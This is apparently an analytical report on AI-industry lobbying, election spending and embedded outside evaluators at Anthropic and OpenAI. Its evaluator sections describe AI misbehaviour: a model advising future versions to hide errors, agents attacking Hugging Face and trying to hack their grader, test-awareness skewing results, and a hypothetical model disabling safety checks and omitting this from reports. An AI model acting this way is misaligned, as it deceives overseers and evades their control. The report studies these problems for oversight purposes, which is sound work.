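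Google spent $3.6 million on lobbying from July to September 2025 and Microsoft spent $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Their latest totals are probably similar. Issue One's list for early 2026, which Tech Oversight Project (2026) reproduces, gives $4.1 million for Google's parent, Alphabet, instead of $2.9 million. The larger figure may include other Alphabet companies.

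Meta spends by far the most on lobbying, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that goes to AI safety. Each filing gives one total for all issues, and Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. It was then fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so some of the increase probably paid for defending its own business.

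The companies' totals are hard to compare because Nvidia reports its spending under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the three companies' third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the accounting methods, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a difference in method would not change the sum of the same three numbers.

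A lobbying filing shows which subjects a company raised and which parts of government it contacted. In the third quarter, Anthropic listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act and the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, among other bills. OpenAI listed safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. OpenAI reported contacting Congress, the White House, the Small Business Administration, and the Departments of Commerce and State.

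Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the subjects listed in a lobbying filing do not show whether the company supported or opposed each provision. If one lab asked Congress to strengthen the audits in the FRONTIER Act and another asked it to delete them, their filings could be identical. Companies also don't have to attach any text they propose, so the public saw Anthropic's draft bill in October only because Politico published it.

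Federal filings also leave out most lobbying of state governments, although states have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. Anyone tracing OpenAI's efforts to change SB 53 would have to look in California's records, and each state has its own rules about what lobbyists must report.

Counts of lobbyists give a rough idea of access. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them. Sludge (2026) reports that 6,110 people lobbied on AI in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. That count includes lobbyists for the tax-software company Intuit, so it reflects interest in AI of every kind.

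### Whose money is in the election groups

Three sets of political groups spent money from the AI industry on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future and Public First each combine super PACs, which must name their donors, with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which does not have to. Meta set up its own super PACs.

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with support from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Leading the Future supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through the super PAC American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million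 advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

*OpenAI draws a line between the company and a cofounder's political donations* (2026) reports OpenAI's June 2026 statement that the company itself had given nothing to super PACs or political campaigns. Cofounder Greg Brockman and his wife donated their own money, though lawmakers may still take it as a sign of what OpenAI wants. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the distinction between their money and the company's less clear by naming OpenAI among companies and people who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. OpenAI's statement, as reported, does not mention nonprofits, and the public might never find out if the company had given to one.

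Meta gave $45 million of company money to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states, and $20 million to a committee for California races (Freeman, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, 2026). The first reports to the tax authorities and the second to California, so a search of federal election records alone could miss the whole $65 million. Meta later added one committee for Republicans and one for Democrats (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*). In July and August 2026, its committees refunded $25 million to the company, which called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them (The Daily Beast, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, 2026).

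Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs called Public First, Jobs and Democracy (which supports Democrats), and Defending Our Values (which supports Republicans). The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending totals below for Leading the Future and Public First come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

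| | Leading the Future | Meta's committees | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company money** | $100,000 from an entity tied to the AI company Perplexity | $65 million from Meta, of which it got $25 million back | $40 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit, not for elections |
| **Personal money** | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and other investors | None reported | Anthropic's chief executive and staff, other named donors, and unnamed donors |
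| **Raised** | $125 million by the end of 2025, by its own count | $65 million before refunds | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own count |
| **Spent on the midterms** | At least $54 million | About $1.2 million on California's race for governor; full total not reported | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Stated aim** | One national framework for AI | State lawmakers who support the American AI industry | AI safeguards, transparency and stronger oversight |
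| **Must it name donors?** | The super PACs must; Build American AI need not | Yes | The super PACs must; Public First Action need not |

Leading the Future had announced $125 million, but its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million by about July, according to the tracker Citation Needed. The larger figure may include gifts to the nonprofit or pledges.

### Anthropic's restricted $40 million

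When Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, reporters assumed it was election money, as in Birnbaum's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Two months later, Anthropic revealed that it had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the donation broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the reports, which made the group look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it was.

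Anthropic gave another $20 million that summer. This time it said from the start that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

Even under this restriction, public education can come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, the tax authorities might not count it as political activity. Gottheimer later introduced the American AI Security Act, the bill that would have the National Security Agency review models before release, though the advertisement is not evidence that Public First influenced the bill.

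Anthropic's gifts can also let Public First Action spend more of other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) must usually keep political activity below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's whole $40 million on public education, it could spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Without Anthropic's gifts, those donors would have had to pay for the education as well.

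By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations directly to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, compared with just over $300,000 from OpenAI's staff, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Campaigns control how they spend these donations, but not how a super PAC spends its money. Anthropic has also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political committee that gives to candidates of both parties. Employees can voluntarily contribute up to $5,000 each a year to fund it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

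The source of much of Public First's election money is still unclear. Public First lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet by April the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Leading the Future names everyone who gives to its super PACs. But the watchdog Campaign Legal Center accuses two of them, Think Big and American Mission, of using shell companies to conceal how they spend the money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

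### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan in October 2025. A month later, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought this was a mistake because Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field and the attack gave him publicity.

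Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements on 10 December. An early one argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Others attacked Bores for having worked at the software company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future.

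The attacks on Bores also prompted spending in his favour. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Over $13 million of that support came from Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of Public First, $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers.

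Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, 39% to 35% with most votes counted. The result should not be credited to Leading the Future, because Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and of Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

Bores's chances also improved while the advertisements ran. In November, the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10%, and by the day before the vote it was 31%. An April poll had him nine points behind, and by May all the polls had the two men within four points of each other. Perhaps he would have risen further without the attacks, but he would also have had less publicity and help from Public First. It is also unclear whether the $19 million worked, since much of it arrived late.

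Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other legislators than about Bores. In 2024, the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, partly to warn politicians not to oppose it. If the campaign against Bores discouraged legislators in the same way, there would be little evidence, because legislators who quietly drop an AI bill rarely say why. Lasher, however, promised not to take his cues from "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

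The victory also hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman cancelled a planned donation of another $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### What the midterm results suggest about influence

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won (85%), with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg reported. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). These rates reflect the groups' choice of candidates more than the effect of their money. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED.

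The most expensive failure was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a second committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First could count Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, as successes. Both won House seats, but they might have won without help because it was a very good year for Democrats.

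The two networks spent mostly in primaries, where fewer people vote and money may have more effect. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of election records, as summarised by HR NEWS. By then, close association with the industry could lose a candidate votes. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

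Candidates who accept the money don't always adopt the donor's position. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails.

Money could still matter a great deal after the election, even if the groups' advertisements won no seats, because their access to lawmakers could help them weaken a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents need to persuade fewer senators than supporters do. To detect this influence, researchers would have to compare what the groups asked for with how the bill's text changed, but public records contain too little information about either.

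The groups agree on more than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some safeguards, including protection for children online, and differ mainly over preemption. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, wants a national framework but says he does not oppose state laws. Carson has fought preemption but told CNBC it would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress dealt with the problems comprehensively. They disagree about how much Congress must do before it overrides the states, which is also the weak point in Anthropic's October draft.

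### What better disclosure could achieve

Congress could require companies to state their position on every bill they lobby on. Iowa already has lobbyists declare whether they are for, against or undecided. If OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, a dated record like this would have made it harder for the company to write in 2026 that it "has supported" the bill. But a lab could declare its support while asking for amendments that remove the most important duties.

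Publishing the proposed text would help more. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite its preemption clause because critics could read it. A law could require companies to post any draft they give to a congressional office, perhaps after a short delay. Lawmakers might lose some useful technical advice as a result. Lobbyists could also get around the law by describing what they want over the phone, though it is hard to request a complicated legal exemption without writing it down.

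The European Union's Transparency Register solves only part of this problem. Lobbyists must register before meeting European commissioners, and they must declare their yearly lobbying spending in broad ranges and list the EU proposals they are trying to influence. Commissioners also publish their meetings with lobbyists. But companies need not state their position or publish what they send. Time magazine obtained OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act through a freedom-of-information request. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so reporters could not have used it to get Anthropic's draft from lawmakers.

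A rule could also require nonprofits to name the donors behind their election spending. This would have identified the people who sent $5.5 million through Public First Action, but it would not have covered Anthropic's $40 million, because that money was not for elections. To reveal corporate influence, the rule would also have to cover large gifts for advertising about legislation. That would be harder to defend in court, since donors to advocacy groups have some constitutional right to privacy.

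Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported on 16 July that Amodei had personally given $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI regulation. The report came three weeks after Bores lost. Faster disclosure of large donations would let voters know, before they vote, who is paying.

Campaign Legal Center thinks disclosure is not enough and wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited sums on elections. Congress could not remove that framework with an ordinary law, because it rests on the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*.

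Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its shareholders could now request a yearly report on its state lobbying, its payments to trade associations, and its gifts to nonprofits, including any conditions attached. They may have to wait, because the federal rule of recent years required someone with $25,000 of shares to hold them for a year before proposing a vote. Such votes are also usually advisory. At Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, shareholders have proposed lobbying reports several times and lost.

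## Whether outside evaluators can see enough and speak freely

Shareholders and voters mostly have to rely on what a lab chooses to tell them. An evaluator working inside the lab can check the original records and publish what it learns, if the lab permits both. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders the same kind of access employees have. Anthropic has come close to keeping that promise with METR. OpenAI has agreed to narrower access, and at least one of its evaluators can interview only employees the company has approved.

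### What a test before release misses

Outside testing used to consist mainly of giving evaluators a nearly finished model before launch. OpenAI has allowed this since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outside teams test whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, carry out cyberattacks and plan laboratory work. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but they come too late to prevent harm from internal use. They also can't show whether a company follows its own procedures. For example, testing a finished model would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June.

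Some misbehaviour appears during training and is hard to find afterwards. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with the training records could search for this behaviour, but one with only the finished model would have to provoke it.

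Test results are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing that a conversation was artificial in about 13% of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. Suppose that Heron, the invented model from earlier, misbehaves in 2% of situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. In 1,000 scenarios, evaluators would expect to see it misbehave 20 times if it recognised none of them. If it recognised 13%, they would see about 17 cases, which is a small error. If it recognised 90%, they would see 2, and may conclude that Heron is ten times safer than it is.

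Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company help with this problem, because the model was not taking a test. Access to internal systems also lets evaluators test the company's defences. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

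### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the lab trained them. Amodei said Anthropic would provide this access immediately, whatever its competitors did. He called the access "permanent" in a post quoted by The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026).

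Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. They would also get desks, access badges and company laptops (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*).

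Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison supports giving evaluators access, since a lab, like a bank, knows far more about its own risks than any outsider does. But a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in and could ask to leave.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to adopt Amodei's suggestion of "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

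In private negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

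Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it sought only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked.

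More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### What the two companies agreed to

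The terms below come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* supplies some details about OpenAI's programme. A dash marks a missing detail.

| | What it examines | Duration | Systems and staff | Who pays | Redaction and publication |
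|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Amodei promised permanent access | Six evaluators, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams | METR's donors | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | One review, after which Anthropic may expand the work | Access for a narrow investigation | — | Needs Anthropic's approval |
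| **Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic** | Models' abilities, resistance to attack and behaviour | — | More limited than METR's | — | More limited than METR's |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months | Six evaluators; selected models and training records; approved staff | — | Can publish unfavourable findings; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
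| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring system | — | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR's donors | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | — | — | — | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
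| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Models' internal workings during training | — | Researchers use Goodfire's own analysis software | — | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest to the September pledge. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

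METR still has less access than an employee might. It can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third could matter for safety. For instance, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would become less useful, and evaluators would need to know. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such information when the stakes justify it, after an internal review.

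SecureBio and Faculty have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. A probation period for newcomers is reasonable, and SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. But Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing a conclusion that Anthropic had underestimated the danger from biological weapons. This is hard to reconcile with a promise of publication without editorial control, unless the promise covered only the top tier.

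OpenAI's programme gives evaluators real access but limits each to a particular subject. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and their planned investigations, but thought the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to fulfil the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, which calls for an outside assessment of a company's controls but does not specify what the assessor may see.

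Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show that engineers had doubted a safeguard that the official documents described as sound.

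OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This doesn't contradict Von Arx's criticism, because an evaluator can have deep access to a few things and none to the rest.

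### How Apollo may use what employees tell it

OpenAI's interview rules could keep an evaluator from reporting something it knows. Apollo may talk freely only to authorised employees. It can suggest more names, but OpenAI decides whether to authorise them. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week to save computing power. Apollo would have to involve the company first, so the engineer could not raise the matter privately. Many people would then decide not to report it, especially after OpenAI dismissed employees who had worked with outside evaluators.

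If an approved engineer told Apollo the same thing, Apollo still couldn't publish it on the engineer's word alone. It would need independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring logs, or formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not learn that someone had switched off a monitor.

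There are two reasons for these rules. An employee can be mistaken, and a false accusation in an independent report could do a good deal of damage. Requiring proof before publication deals with that risk. A company also needs to stop staff from revealing secrets unrelated to the assessment, and narrow redactions deal with this. Neither measure requires the company to know who wants to talk to the evaluator.

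### What access yielded in two investigations

Two investigations that began before either programme show what evaluators can learn inside a lab and what can happen to their findings. METR and Redwood Research carried out the first at OpenAI, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the title of its report, METR called this a "brief" investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

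The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan the researchers would have based their conclusions on a less complete record. The episode suggests how useful a permanent presence could be, since visitors have to notice that something is missing before their time runs out.

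Outsiders learned a good deal from the investigation. Amodei drew on it in his September essay when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He wrote that they had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Hugging Face had found evidence of the intrusion on its own servers, but it could not have explained the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's transcripts.

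OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report, and the two organizations also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

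This is the best evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators publish, because the evaluators admitted it themselves. The admission does not mean that they hid a damning result, but a change of emphasis can still matter. "OpenAI first gave us incomplete records" and "OpenAI gave us complete records by our third visit" are both accurate, but most readers would take the first as criticism and the second as praise.

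The other investigation was METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, which was inconvenient for a company that was about to sell shares and whose chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

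Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed much of the evidence for it, which kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify. He said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

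The second reason is strong. If Anthropic had found a way to use AI agents that doubled the pace of its research, publishing it could have sped up every other lab. But the two reasons overlap almost completely, because whatever would help a rival speed up is also commercially valuable. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic removed a passage to protect the public or its profits. Anthropic could help by labelling each redaction with its reason and letting METR state whether it agreed.

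Anthropic's October terms might have kept more of the evidence public. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what the company can redact. A chart of how fast unreleased models were improving does not obviously fit any of these. However, the acceleration study was separate from the embedded programme, and METR's first report under the new terms will be a better test of how narrow the categories are.

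### Unfavourable findings that METR has published

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that an evaluator can do so and keep its access. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote of the February 2026 report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic's chief executive had approved the safety argument that METR found inadequate, although METR agreed that the risk was very low.

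METR updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to its own report. The criticism quoted above appears in the updated version. METR kept the original review available and explained the differences between the two.

For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR (2025) both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk that models might sabotage the company's work. A reviewer with both drafts can tell the public whether the redacted passages weaken the argument without revealing their contents. But METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer determined to mislead it.

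Employee-like access should make deception harder, because an evaluator who can open the training logs doesn't have to rely on the company's summary of them. A lab could still deceive evaluators by keeping a project off the systems they use. Detecting that would take something closer to the higher AI Assurance Levels, in which auditors account for a lab's computing power.

### Testing a safety claim by trying to refute it

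At OpenAI, Apollo will not look for problems in general. In its approach, the company states a claim about safety and the evaluator tries to refute it. The four claims in the OpenAI pilot are:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning working against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
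4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

A claim like this is much easier to check than a promise to train models responsibly, because the evaluator can work out in advance what would prove it false. To check the claim about training, for example, Apollo will get relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning results, including the scores models received and, where available, their written reasoning, according to UA.News. It will also be able to question copies of a model saved at different points in training.

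Suppose Apollo were testing this claim for Heron. It might proceed as follows:

- **Define subversion.** Apollo and the lab agree to count any attempt in which Heron switches off a safety check and leaves this out of its final report.
- **Search the records.** Among 100,000 attempts at coding tasks, Apollo finds 200 that fit the definition.
- **Compare the scores.** The 200 attempts earned an average of 0.9 out of 1. Other attempts at the same tasks averaged 0.6. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns high scores, so the training was rewarding subversion.
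- **Compare saved copies.** Apollo gives early and late copies of Heron the same new tasks. If the early copy switches off the check in 1% of attempts and the late copy does so in 6%, Heron has probably learned the behaviour during training.

The comparison has to use the same tasks, because Heron might have switched off checks mostly on easy tasks, where it would have scored well anyway. If the difference held up, the claim would be false, and the lab would know which tasks to fix.

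A clean result would be harder to interpret. Suppose Apollo read 1,000 attempts chosen at random from a run of 10 million and found no subversion. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate would be below 0.3% (3 divided by the sample size) with 95% confidence, which still allows for up to 30,000 cases in the whole run. Apollo could search all 10 million attempts with software, but it would find only the kinds of subversion the software could recognise.

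The strength of the other three claims therefore depends partly on the fourth. If a model can subvert its developers without leaving signs in its reasoning, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. The fourth claim may also be the hardest to defend, because GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning.

Limits on access also make it harder to confirm a claim than to refute it. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo saw the scores for only half the training tasks, it could still refute the claim with a clear example from that half, but it could not confirm the claim because the problem might be in the other half. Apollo will state which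 questions it could not assess, and readers should give that part of its reports as much attention as the conclusions.

The larger weakness is that a company can agree to claims it expects to survive and leave out the ones it doubts. The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June would not fit neatly under any of the four, because the mistake was human. METR has more freedom in its own assessment at OpenAI, where it chooses what to look for within the selected training run and can change course as it learns more. The two methods work well together because an open-ended search can find a problem that nobody had thought to make a claim about, and evaluators can then test a precise claim that the company has fixed it.

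### Money, other business and continued access

Anthropic says evaluators should own no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty is the hardest case for that standard because it belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that helps large companies adopt Claude under a partnership with Anthropic announced in December 2025. If Faculty reported a flaw serious enough to make those companies hesitate, Accenture could lose business.

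Faculty's staff might well ignore that pressure. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". But outsiders cannot check whether Faculty softened a report for Accenture's sake, and Anthropic may also have the right to approve the report. Faculty could disclose how much Accenture earns from its work with Anthropic and bar anyone who sells Claude from seeing a draft.

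Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a different concern because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the company's models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work can still make models safer, but a contractor who helps build a safeguard is badly placed to judge whether it is good enough. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

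METR relies on donations and takes no payment from labs for its work, so it doesn't depend on clients' fees. But labs do give it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a lab that cut off the tokens would hurt all of this work.

METR is well funded for a nonprofit, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but OpenAI reportedly considered paying about 70 times as much for Goodfire. METR competes with the labs for researchers, and it has spread its staff across embedded work at both companies, reviews of risk reports, tests before release and investigations of incidents. Much of what the public knows about risks inside frontier labs now comes from METR, and few others could replace it if it made a mistake or fell out with a lab.

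METR's work for several labs also makes their fear of leaks more understandable. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. At Anthropic, an internal wall prevents even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects from seeing what the embedded team sees. OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Precautions like these protect secrets without giving the lab control over the findings.

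None of them removes a lab's power to choose its evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Some contracts also formally restrict what evaluators can publish. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and the company may regard much of the evidence about risk as confidential.

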